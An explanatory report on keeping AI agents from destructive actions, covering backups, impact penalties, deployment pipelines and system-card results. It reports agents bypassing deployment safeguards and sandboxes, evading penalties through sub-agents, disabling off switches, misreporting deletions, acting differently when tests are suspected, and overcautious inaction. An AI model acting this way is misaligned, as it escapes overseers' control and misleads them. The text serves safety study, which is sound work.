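The delay before a deletion becomes permanent has to be longer than the time people need to notice the mistake. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on Friday, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday evening, before most staff are back. Seven days would cover the weekend, but data that the shop uses once a month needs a delay of more than a month. The shop pays to store the deleted data in the meantime, and a long delay is unsuitable when a customer has a legal right to prompt erasure of their data.

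Backups protect against deletion only if the same mistake can't destroy them too. They should be kept in a separate account, where the agent's credentials can't delete or overwrite them. A live replica, which is a second database that copies every change, helps when a machine breaks but can't replace a backup, because it copies a deletion within seconds.

The time between backups determines how much data a company can lose. If a shop takes 50 orders an hour and backs up its data at 2 a.m., a deletion at 5 p.m. destroys 15 hours of orders, or 750. With hourly backups, it would lose about 50 at most.

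A restore drill tests whether the backup is usable. An engineer restores it to a spare system, starts the shop's software there, checks that recent orders are present and records how long everything took. Copying two terabytes at 200 megabytes a second takes almost three hours. The engineer may also find that a table is missing, or that the only key to an encrypted backup is on the volume the backup is supposed to replace. An agent could do much of this work, provided that its credentials for the drill don't give it access to the live system.

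### Are reversible actions safe?

Letting agents do anything the company can reverse is a sensible rule for a private draft or a test database, but it is too permissive for many live systems.

If an agent makes a folder of invoices public and then makes it private again, anyone who downloaded the invoices still has them. Waghmare and Sufi therefore classify an action by its least reversible effect. Under their rules, a company can't give a disclosure a lower rating because it has a backup. Whoever judges the action has to consider who might see the result as well as whether the old setting still exists.

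Customers also feel the effects of a change before anyone undoes it. If the new database column breaks the checkout for 40 minutes, the shop misses about 33 orders, and restoring the column doesn't bring them back. STRATUS has the same limitation, because it compares severity at the beginning and end of a transaction, but customers would be using the service while the score was at 30. On the AIOpsLab problems, STRATUS retried at least once in more than 80% of cases and at least five times in more than 30%. On a live service, each failed attempt could cause another period of errors.

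Undo also can't help until someone recognises the mistake. In 31% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent or a tool flagged something wrong, but no response removed the faulty state. They judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. AgentRewind's note about the failed attempt might help in some of those runs, but only if the agent has correctly worked out what went wrong.

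Even when a change is easy to reverse, its irreversible effects can accumulate until someone notices the mistake. If the agent enters the wrong tax rate in the settings file, an engineer can correct it in a minute. But at 50 orders an hour, the shop will have sent about 108,000 wrong invoices after 90 days. Restoring the old file fixes only future invoices, and the shop has to correct each earlier one separately.

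## Impact penalties in alignment research

Permissions, staged rollouts and backups limit the damage after an agent has made a bad choice. Alignment researchers have also tried to make bad choices less likely by lowering the agent's score in proportion to how much it changes its surroundings. Most have used reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward and gradually learns which actions bring the highest total reward.

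### A reward that covers only the task

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that is rewarded for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward depends only on the box. Leaving the vase out of the reward amounts to giving it a value of zero, so the robot would break it to save a single second. The designer could subtract points for a broken vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such accident in advance.

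"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested a general penalty for changing the environment. People have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an accidental change is more likely to make things worse than better. Different tasks also share many side effects. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so a penalty that works for one might work for the other.

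Current agents still cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, the agent also made a change the user had not authorised.

### The penalty formula

Most proposals have the same form:

total reward = task reward − λ × d(actual state, baseline state)

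A state is a full description of the agent's surroundings at one moment. For a server, this includes the files, the settings and the running programs. The baseline is the state the designer uses for comparison, and the deviation measure d is a number that increases with the difference between a state and the baseline. The weight λ (lambda) sets how large the penalty is for a given deviation. At λ = 0 the agent ignores its side effects, and at a very high λ it does best by doing nothing.

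A penalty is more flexible than a ban because it allows side effects when the task is valuable enough. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare an agent that might break a vase on its way across a room with one that has to break eggs to make an omelette. A ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette. Suppose the agent loses 10 points for each breakage but gains 50 for the omelette and 1 for the shortcut past the vase. It will break the eggs and walk around the vase.

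### What to compare with

The simplest baseline is the state things were in when the agent began. This works if nothing else causes changes. But on a shop's live server, each new order moves the database further from its starting state, so the agent could reduce its penalty by blocking orders. Researchers call this interference. Krakovna and colleagues tested for it with a small game in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent can reach its goal just as quickly without touching the sushi. But nobody can restore the dish once the customer has eaten it, so a penalty based on the starting state gives the agent a reason to take it off the belt.

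The inaction baseline is the state that would exist now if the agent had never acted. In a game where a customer would eat the sushi anyway, an agent judged against this baseline has no reason to interfere. But the baseline can lead an agent to undo its own good work, which researchers call offsetting. In another game, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would carry it over the edge. Because the vase would have broken without the agent, an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Similarly, a server agent could compress old files to free up space, collect its reward and then decompress them.

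*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which at each step compares the result of the agent's latest action with the result of doing nothing instead. Once the agent has taken the vase off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent is penalized for the rescue at most once and gains nothing by putting the vase back.

An immediate comparison would miss delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one moment later. By the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at the latest step. The agent therefore has to simulate two futures, one that begins with its action and one that begins with doing nothing, and compare them over several steps. These simulations are called rollouts, but they are unrelated to staged software rollouts.

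### Relative reachability

The designer also has to choose how to measure deviation from the baseline. Counting the objects that have moved would penalize pushing a crate to the middle of the floor as much as pushing it into a corner, where it gets stuck. A measure based on whether the agent can still return to the baseline state gives every irreversible action the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase could break a hundred more without further penalty.

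Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which measures how many possible states an action puts out of reach:

d(s; b) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the actual state, b is the baseline and N is the number of possible states. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to another state x. The formula averages the loss of reachability over every possible x, counting any gain as zero.

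In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can reach a state and 0 if it can't. Suppose a small system has 1,000 possible states and the agent could reach all of them after doing nothing. The penalty is 0.1 if it can reach only 900 after deleting a folder, and 0.7 if it can reach only 300 after wiping the disk. A discounted version also accounts for delay by multiplying R by, say, 0.99 for each step needed to reach the state, so a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90.

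### Attainable utility preservation

Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, although people care about some much more than others. It also requires a comparison of every pair of states, which is impossible for anything much larger than a board game. Turner and colleagues' attainable utility preservation replaces the states with a limited set of side goals:

total reward = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

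R(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could achieve on side goal i by taking that action and then pursuing only that goal. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing. The penalty is the total change in what the agent could achieve, divided by the total it could achieve after doing nothing, so that the units of the side goals don't matter.

The agent only has to keep roughly the same ability to pursue the side goals, without having to pursue them. Turner and colleagues reasoned that goals tend to depend on the same things. For example, spilled paint in a factory gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor. An agent that preserves its options for many goals will therefore often preserve them for the goal its designers intended, even if nobody wrote it down.

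The vertical bars in the formula mean that it penalizes gains in the agent's ability to achieve side goals as well as losses. Although a more capable agent might be useful, penalizing gains matters when somebody is about to switch the agent off. Disabling the switch would increase the agent's ability to achieve nearly every side goal, and a penalty for losses alone would not penalize that.

### Results in small games

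Turner and colleagues tested their method in five gridworlds, small games where an agent moves one square at a time. In each game, the agent could finish its task or cause a particular side effect. They changed one part of the penalty at a time to see what went wrong. A "yes" means the agent achieved the best available outcome.

| Penalty | Keeps crate out of corner | Avoids a person | Leaves off switch working | Leaves rescued vase safe | Lets a pallet pass |
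|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, full method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

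The failures support the explanations above. The starting-state baseline caused interference with the pallet, the inaction baseline caused offsetting, and penalizing only losses left the off switch unprotected. Relative reachability did worse mainly because of its baseline and its focus on losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used the same baseline and type of penalty as their own method.

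In these tests, about five random side goals were enough to protect the crate. The penalty weight, λ, mattered more. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task in the games that ended at a goal square. Finishing ended the game and reduced the value the agent could get from every side goal to zero, so the scaled penalty was exactly 1 before weighting. The total reward for finishing was therefore 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

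Krakovna and colleagues found similar results. They scored each agent from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the best. In the sushi game, an agent without a penalty scored 0.8, while one using relative reachability with the starting-state baseline scored 0, so a badly designed penalty was worse than none. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both did well in the sushi, vase and crate games. But the researchers chose each λ using a hidden score that already counted the side effect, a score the designer of a real system would not have.

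*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns its reward by building or removing certain patterns, and a separate score, which the agent never receives, measures the damage to green patterns. Each game has billions of possible states. According to the paper, impact measures at the time needed further research before anyone could apply them to such large, changing worlds.

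*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the penalty with a single side goal, which a small neural network generated from random exploration. The table compares the resulting agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

| SafeLife task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
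| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

Surprisingly, a single random side goal helped, and Turner and colleagues could only suggest reasons why. They were also surprised that four or eight side goals worked less well than one. A simpler penalty for any change from the starting state reduced side effects further in two of the tasks, but the agent trained with it received less reward, and usually none when new cells appeared at random. The attainable-utility agent stopped moving if the penalty weight λ was too high.

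These agents played the levels they had trained on, although the method still reduced side effects in a further test with new levels each time. They could also cause any amount of damage while learning. That is harmless in a game, but a company can't let an agent learn by deleting its databases.

### A server with a full disk

To see how the penalty changes an agent's choice, suppose a server's disk is full and the agent has to free space. It can compress the logs (records of past activity), delete them, or delete the whole storage volume and create an empty one. The task reward depends only on how much space the agent frees. The designer has chosen three side goals and scores each from 0 to 1.

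| Action | Task reward | Customer data restorable | Requests served | Logs readable | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Compress logs | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.033 |
| Delete logs | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Recreate volume | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 |

For the last action, the three side goals change by 1, 0.1 and 1, which gives a mean of 0.7. The total reward is the task reward minus λ times the mean change:

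| Action | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Compress logs | 0.70 | 0.68 | **0.67** | −0.13 |
| Delete logs | 0.90 | **0.73** | 0.57 | −7.43 |
| Recreate volume | **1.00** | 0.65 | 0.30 | −16.50 |

Without a penalty, the agent destroys the customer data to gain a little more space. Deleting the logs becomes the best choice when the penalty weight λ passes about 0.27, and compressing them becomes the best choice when λ passes about 0.67. When λ exceeds 21, the agent leaves the disk full.

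The designer never had to write "do not recreate the volume", but the result depends heavily on the side goals. If "requests served" were the only one, recreating the volume would change it by only 0.1, and at λ = 0.5 that action would again have the highest total, 0.95. Raising λ above 1 would save the customer data, but no value of λ would save the logs, because compressing and deleting them would both carry no penalty and deleting them frees more space.

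### When doing nothing is harmful

The example assumes that the server keeps working if the agent does nothing, but a full disk may stop it. If every request would soon fail without the agent's help, "requests served" is 0 in the baseline, and keeping the service running counts as a change of 1. The mean change from compressing the logs then rises from 0.033 to 0.367, and the agent leaves the disk full at any λ above about 1.9, even though this causes an outage.

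Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object to using inaction as the baseline for any task that needs continuous control, because a self-driving car that suddenly does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. This baseline can also leave harm unpenalized. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if doing nothing on a winding road means a crash, the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway.

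One reply is to replace inaction with a policy known to be safe, such as staying in lane. Experts can write such a policy for a familiar task, but Lindner and colleagues considered the general problem unsolved. Another possible remedy is to count only losses. In the disk example, this would lower the change from compressing the logs back to 0.033, but it would also remove the protection for the off switch.

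### Good and bad undoing

The stepwise baseline prevents an agent from putting the rescued vase back on the belt, but agents sometimes should undo their actions. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, where the wind will knock over a vase inside if the door stays open. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the expected breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so the penalty gives it no reason to close the door. A server agent that opens a network port for a test should likewise close it afterwards.

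Researchers had already suggested letting the agent undo anything, but rewarding it for as long as the task stayed done. Lindner and colleagues objected that a reward large enough to prevent bad undoing might also outweigh other side effects, that many tasks have no clear finish, and that an agent that keeps earning rewards has a reason to avoid being switched off. They suggested mapping cause and effect instead. The agent would leave alone whatever follows from completing the task, such as the intact vase, but could reverse temporary steps like opening the door. So far the method is only theoretical, and it applies only to tasks with a clear goal.

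*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) considers a compromise in which the agent plans several steps at once and compares the whole plan with doing nothing for the same period. The agent would then have a reason to clean up after itself within the plan, but not to reverse older changes that people may now rely on.

Planning several steps at once would help with another weakness. In Turner and colleagues' rollouts, the agent takes one action and then stops. Lindner and colleagues note that such an agent could consider a jump but could not plan its landing, and they recommend simulating what the agent intends to do next. Restarting a database on a server begins with stopping it, so a rollout that ends after one action would show a database that stays down.

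### Deciding which changes matter

An impact penalty can reduce the total amount of change without preventing the most harmful changes. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It might choose a reaction that produces a small amount of poison over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Adjusting the penalty's weight, λ, doesn't help, because the AI shuts the plant down if λ is high and produces the poison if λ is low.

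Side goals can include people's health, but then the designer has to list what people value, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. Randomly chosen side goals don't require such a list but may miss something important. In the disk example, a random goal that didn't depend on the logs would not protect them.

In some environments, every action has enormous effects. Moving a hand can eventually change the weather, so a sufficiently detailed forecast would differ completely from the baseline whatever the agent did. The agent would either do nothing or, with a lower λ, receive about the same penalty for a harmless action as for a disaster. Lindner and colleagues fear that this will get worse as agents become better at prediction. One remedy is to describe the world in less detail. Another is to compare probabilities instead of two particular futures, since walking across a room may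 change the date of the next storm but hardly changes how likely storms are. Lindner and colleagues knew of no working version of this second idea.

Naiff and Goel agree that any useful measure has to reflect what people care about, but argue that impact may be easier to learn than values. People who disagree about whether an invasion is justified can still agree that it's a major event. A designer could also take the highest impact rating that anyone gives an action, since a rating that is too high only makes the agent more cautious.

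Naiff and Goel suggest training a separate classifier on human ratings of impact. This seems more promising for servers than counting changed files, because most engineers would agree that deleting a customer database matters more than deleting a cache. But Naiff and Goel acknowledge that an agent might find harmful actions that the classifier rates too low.

### Setting the weight

The useful range of λ can be narrow. When doing nothing causes an outage, the agent compresses the logs only if λ is between about 0.67 and 1.9. Suppose a designer starts with λ = 20, to be safe, and keeps dividing it by ten until the agent acts. The agent leaves the disk full at 20 and at 2. At 0.2, it recreates the volume and destroys the customer data.

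Smaller steps would have found the safe range, but the designer cannot know how small they need to be. Lindner and colleagues give this as a reason not to rely on the usual method of starting with a high value and lowering it. Naiff and Goel add that some harm may appear long after the designer has chosen a value.

The weight may also need to change over time. *PROVE* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, notes that the right weight for a harm penalty varies between tasks and models and shifts during training.

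### Ways round the penalty

Attainable utility preservation measures what the agent itself can do, so the agent could avoid the penalty by acting through another program. Naiff and Goel describe an agent that creates a second agent it does not control. The second agent can gather resources and power without increasing the first agent's abilities, so the first incurs little or no penalty. The first agent could also persuade a person to do the work.

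Measures that describe the world directly would not have this loophole. Naiff and Goel discuss an earlier proposal to predict billions of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the Shanghai stock market's closing price, and penalise any departure from what would have happened without the agent. A second agent's effects would show up in such a list. But somebody would have to choose the facts, and predicting them all is far beyond a practical server tool.

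The agent may also simply be wrong about what its actions will affect. The PocketOS agent believed that deleting a volume would affect only a test system. If the agent in the disk example made the same mistake, it would expect all three side goals to stay at 1. Recreating the volume would then appear to have no impact, and the agent would choose to do it at every value of λ.

Naiff and Goel also worry that an agent could lower its penalty by adopting false beliefs about its impact. They found little research on this problem or on honest mistakes in an agent's model of the world. Honest mistakes are more pressing for coding agents because they have already contributed to real deletions.

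### Language-model agents

Few researchers have applied impact measures to language-model agents. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous* (2025) still described the measures as limited to fairly simple environments such as gridworlds, because they require states that the agent can observe. A coding agent sees only the files and command outputs it asks for. Waghmare and Sufi cite relative reachability as a precedent for their levels of reversibility, but they classify tools rather than calculate a penalty.

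*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) is the closest application. It adapts attainable utility preservation so that language models can supply the scores. The main agent rates each possible action for usefulness, and several weaker models, called overseers, score each action on qualities such as honesty or harm. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for that action and their scores for a cautious baseline action. The system picks the action for which usefulness minus λ times the penalty is highest.

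The system also adjusts λ as it runs:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

In the simplest case, the loss is 1 after a violation and 0 after a clean step. α is the violation rate the designer will accept, and η sets the size of each adjustment to λ. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.15, a violation raises λ by 0.085 and a clean step lowers it by 0.015, so λ stays level on average when 15% of steps are violations. Overman and Bayati proved that the long-run violation rate can't stay above α, provided that the baseline action is always safe, the overseers' scores always distinguish other actions from it, and the system learns of each violation.

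The test used a text adventure game that labels unethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. The table gives averages over ten games of 100 steps each.

| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the most cautious action | 0% | 35.0 |

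The 15% target cut violations by about two fifths without clearly reducing reward, but stricter targets reduced it substantially. In a separate test on code repairs, some deliberately flawed, the share of flawed repairs that got through also stayed close to the target, but the agent fixed fewer bugs than it did without oversight.

This is weaker evidence for general impact penalties than it may seem, because the cautious baseline in the game was the action with the fewest detected violations, so the system already needed a definition of harm. Overman and Bayati also acknowledge that controlling an average rate is a poor way to prevent rare catastrophes. An agent that deletes one customer database in 1,000 steps has a violation rate of only 0.1%.

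In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a small language model on terminal tasks with a penalty for each harmful command, such as one that drops a database. Violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per run. Task success was 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without it. This difference is within the range of chance, but both rates were so low that a real decline could easily have gone unnoticed. The model also issued about three times as many productive commands, so it hadn't simply become passive.

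In a separate test with the penalty but no reward for finishing the task, the model never succeeded, because it could avoid every penalty by doing nothing. Li and Shi penalise a list of forbidden acts that a program can recognise, so their penalty covers only known mistakes.

Researchers who train models to repair code have tried a much simpler measure of impact, the size of the edit. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) found that a model rewarded only for correctness made more correct repairs as training went on, but also rewrote more code that didn't need changing. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted small faults in 400 problems and found that even strong models such as GPT-5.5 made unnecessary edits. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to make smaller edits with the least loss of other skills.

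*CROCODIL* (2026) adjusts for the size of the task by comparing the model's edit with the one a human developer made. It measures the size of each edit as (changed characters + 1) × (changed lines + 1). The similarity reward is 1 / (1 + α × model's edit size / developer's edit size), where α now sets the strength of the penalty. For example, if the developer changed 39 characters on one line, the developer's edit size is 80. With α set to 1, a model edit of the same size gets a reward of 0.5, while one that changes 399 characters on 19 lines has a size of 8,000 and gets about 0.01.

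*PreciseCoder* (2026) objects that edit size is only weakly related to whether the code passes its tests, so a model trained to make smaller edits solves fewer problems. Its method instead rewards models for finding and repairing the faulty parts. Edit size is an even worse guide to harm on a live system, where deleting a storage volume changes no code.

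## Comparing deployment controls with impact penalties

Impact penalties and deployment pipelines both measure how far the state after an action differs from a reference, and respond if the difference is too large. The table pairs each part of a penalty with the nearest engineering control.

| Part of the penalty | Nearest deployment control | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A canary's control group, or a preview of planned changes | The agent predicts its baseline, while engineers measure a control group |
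| Deviation measure | Error rates, or the number of resources touched | The penalty tries to cover every change, the control only what engineers chose to monitor |
| Weight λ | A hard limit or an approval threshold | λ sets a price that a valuable task can outweigh |
| Reachability | A tested restore | The agent estimates what it could recover, while a drill shows what the company can |

### Baseline and control group

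The control group in a canary deployment works like an inaction baseline. Its unchanged servers show roughly what would have happened without the change, so nobody has to simulate that outcome.

A control group also works when doing nothing is harmful. If disks are filling up on every server, the unchanged servers begin to fail and the repaired ones look better by comparison. A health check that rejects a change only if it makes things worse would allow the repair, but a penalty that counts improvements as impact would discourage it.

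However, a control group requires many similar machines, and a company may have only one customer database. For a service on a single machine, Meta's checker compares measurements with those from an earlier period, according to KL and colleagues. This comparison has the same weakness as the similar starting-state baseline, because anything else that changed in the meantime affects the result. A change can also harm the control group along with the canary. If the changed servers overload a database that all the servers share, errors rise in both groups and the comparison shows no difference. A fixed limit on the error rate would still catch this.

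Many infrastructure-as-code tools can preview a command by listing the resources it would create, alter or delete. The preview comes before the command can do any harm, but it covers only direct changes. It might list a deleted volume and omit the nine customer services that depend on it. It also relies on the tool's record of what exists, and on Alexey Grigorev's new laptop the automation could not distinguish the real system from duplicates.

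### Deviation and error rates

Error rates are a cruder measure of impact than attainable utility, but engineers can measure them today. Counting affected resources is cruder still, because compressing 500 log files would count 500 times as much as deleting the customer database. Both impact penalties and deployment controls require somebody to decide which changes matter, by choosing side goals for the penalty or measurements for the pipeline.

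Health checks usually return only a pass or fail. KL and colleagues are extending theirs to report how badly and how widely a change missed a threshold, so that the pipeline can respond in proportion. For example, the pipeline might pause a release after a slight failure on a few servers, but reverse it immediately after a severe failure across a region. This would bring health checks closer to the graded measure used in an impact penalty.

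### Prices and limits

The weight λ determines how many points the agent loses for side effects. In the full-disk example, recreating the volume has a mean change of 0.7, so at λ = 0.5 the agent loses 0.35 points. That penalty was enough to make deleting the logs the higher-scoring choice. But if the designer doubled every task reward because free space had become more urgent, recreating the volume would score 1.65 and deleting the logs 1.63. The agent would destroy the customer data again, although the harm had not changed.

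A hard limit on the mean change applies regardless of the reward. Any limit between 0.033 and 0.333 would allow compression and block both deletions, however urgent the task. But changes below the limit carry no penalty, so the agent has no reason to choose the smallest. A limit can also go wrong if the change is measured from a bad baseline. If doing nothing would cause an outage, compression has a mean change of 0.367, and a limit of 0.333 would block it too.

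An approval threshold leaves the trade-off to a person, so it works only if that person reads the request. Lindner and colleagues observe that blocking unusual actions interferes less with an agent's normal work than blocking common ones. A coding agent edits files all day but rarely needs to delete a storage volume, so its permissions can exclude deleting volumes with little disruption to its work.

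### Reachability and restore drills

A well-protected backup sits in an account that the agent can't use. An agent judged by relative reachability would therefore treat a deleted volume as lost forever, even if an engineer could restore it within an hour.

Predictions about recovery can also be wrong, as when the Replit agent wrongly reported that a deletion was permanent. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the recovery steps their POLAR system generates are "not proof that recovery will succeed." A restore drill is much better evidence, though only for the data in the backup.

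### The full disk in a deployment pipeline

Suppose a company has 100 servers whose disks are filling up. Each server holds its own logs and the records of 1% of the customers. The company backs up the records every night but not the logs. The agent's credential lets it submit changes to the log files through the pipeline, but not delete volumes.

| Agent's proposal | Permissions | Staged rollout | Recovery |
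|---|---|---|---|
| Compress the logs | Allowed | One server first, then the rest if errors and processor load stay normal | Decompress them |
| Delete the logs | Allowed | Passes, because customers' requests don't need old logs | None, unless the pipeline copied them elsewhere first |
| Recreate the volume | Blocked | Never starts | Not needed |

Delayed deletion would not solve the problem with the logs, because files in a recycle folder on the same disk still take up space. The pipeline would have to move them to other storage.

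The pipeline would pass either deletion or compression of the logs, so the agent's preference decides which happens. Without a penalty, the agent deletes them, because deletion earns 0.9 points and compression earns 0.7. The company might not notice until somebody investigating a fraud months later needs the logs. With a penalty at λ = 1, the agent compresses them instead.

The pipeline is safer for the volume than the penalty. At λ = 0.2, the penalty allows the agent to recreate the volume, and no value of λ helps if the agent mistakes the live volume for a test disk. The pipeline's permission blocks the request in both cases.

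If someone had made the permission too broad, the pipeline would recreate the volume on one server first. Even if only one in ten requests to that server then failed, its error rate would be about 100 times the normal 0.1%, and the health check would stop the rollout before it reached a second server. Engineers could restore that server's records from the nightly backup, but 1% of the customers would lose up to a day of changes.

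The two approaches also differ when the full disks are about to stop the service. An agent with an inaction baseline and λ above about 1.9 leaves the disks full. The pipeline would allow compression, but it can't make an overcautious agent propose it.

### Inside the agent and outside it

An impact penalty influences which plan the agent chooses. If the designer applies the penalty during training, the agent doesn't normally calculate it after deployment, but relies on learned habits that may or may not carry over to a new situation. If a program applies the penalty to each decision, as in Overman and Bayati's system, the program has to predict the effects of every option.

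A pipeline can enforce a permission without such a prediction, whatever the agent intends. But it can only accept or reject what the agent proposes. An agent without good judgement may submit one bad plan after another until the pipeline accepts a harmful one.

The pipeline also stays independent only as long as the agent can't change it. In tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a user asked the model to deploy emergency changes from an unreviewed branch (a separate line of work on the code), but a safeguard allowed deployments only from the main branch. Astra added an exception to the deployment script and then tried to deploy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in an external tester's sandbox to read files outside it. Training an agent to respect limits therefore helps protect the pipeline,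 and limits the agent can't edit compensate when that training fails.

Neither approach handles delayed harm well. A penalty covers only the period the agent simulates, and a health check covers only its waiting period, so either could have missed the defect that lay dormant in Microsoft's gateways for three months.

Small harms can add up in the same way. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks and after each one leaves behind a storage volume costing $2 a month. No single volume would exceed a sensible spending limit or incur a large penalty, but together they cost $2,000 a month.

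Several agents can also do harm that none of them would do alone. Suppose two agents each delete one of two copies of a table at the same moment. Each agent's baseline still includes the other copy, so each deletion counts as almost no loss. A pipeline that checks the requests separately could approve both for the same reason. Preventing this requires checking the combined result or allowing only one deletion to run at a time.

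### Training against destructive actions

The closest commercial equivalent of an impact penalty is the training that AI companies give their models to avoid destructive actions. OpenAI found that its Codex models were more likely to attempt such actions when they encountered edits the user had made during the task. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI addressed this with reinforcement learning in which a simulated user made edits that conflicted with the agent's work, and the agent was rewarded if it did not revert them. In the terms of an impact penalty, the user's edits are the baseline and reverting them is the deviation. OpenAI needed no general measure of impact because this training targets one kind of side effect.

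OpenAI also built a test of whether a model preserves the user's changes, and a perfect score is 1. The first five scores below come from OwnYourAI, which reproduces results from the GPT-5.3-Codex card, and the last two come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

| Model | Score for avoiding destructive actions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 |
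| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 |

The largest improvement came with the new training. But OpenAI added instructions to Codex about conflicting edits at the same time, so the training may not explain the whole improvement. With GPT-5.6, the company stopped relying on extra cautious instructions, and the score fell slightly. OpenAI may also have changed the test between the two cards.

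An agent that did nothing would get a perfect score for avoidance. OpenAI therefore also measures how often a model completes a difficult task correctly without overwriting the user's data. GPT-5.5 and Sol both scored 0.44, so Sol failed the task in nearly half of the runs in which it preserved the data. The score for a related skill, undoing one's own changes without destroying the user's, rose from 0.18 to 0.52, according to bayesiansapien's *GPT-5.5* (2026), a summary of that model's launch and system card.

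Anthropic also tests for excessive caution. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes simulated tasks in which the agent is under time pressure, can't ask anyone for help and can hardly finish without side effects. The agent fails if it takes a destructive action or gives up without looking for a safe alternative. Mythos Preview was destructive in 0.3% of runs and ineffective in another 0.5%, a significant improvement on earlier Claude models.

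Anthropic also collected real coding sessions in which a model had behaved destructively. It cut each session off just before the destructive action and had two models choose the next step. Each model chose a destructive action less than half the time. An agent may therefore behave well on one attempt and badly on the next, so one run without destructive actions is weak evidence that it is safe.

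### Results for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to take care with consequential actions and to follow a confirmation policy, which sets out when to ask the user before acting. The system card compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol in several tests.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome in office tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with the confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
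| Destructive action in office tasks, without the policy | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get round a refusal by Codex's automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Severe misbehaviour in simulated Codex tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI made the office tasks deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files, so the rates on those tasks don't apply to everyday use. The last row covers tasks closer to ordinary coding work and shows a smaller relative improvement. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own employees and had each model produce a new final turn, while another model simulated the tools. An automatic monitor flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra.

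Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so Astra may have behaved better because it detected signs of a test. When OpenAI excluded cases where either model mentioned a possible test, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. But a model can detect signs of a test without mentioning them, so this check doesn't rule out that explanation.

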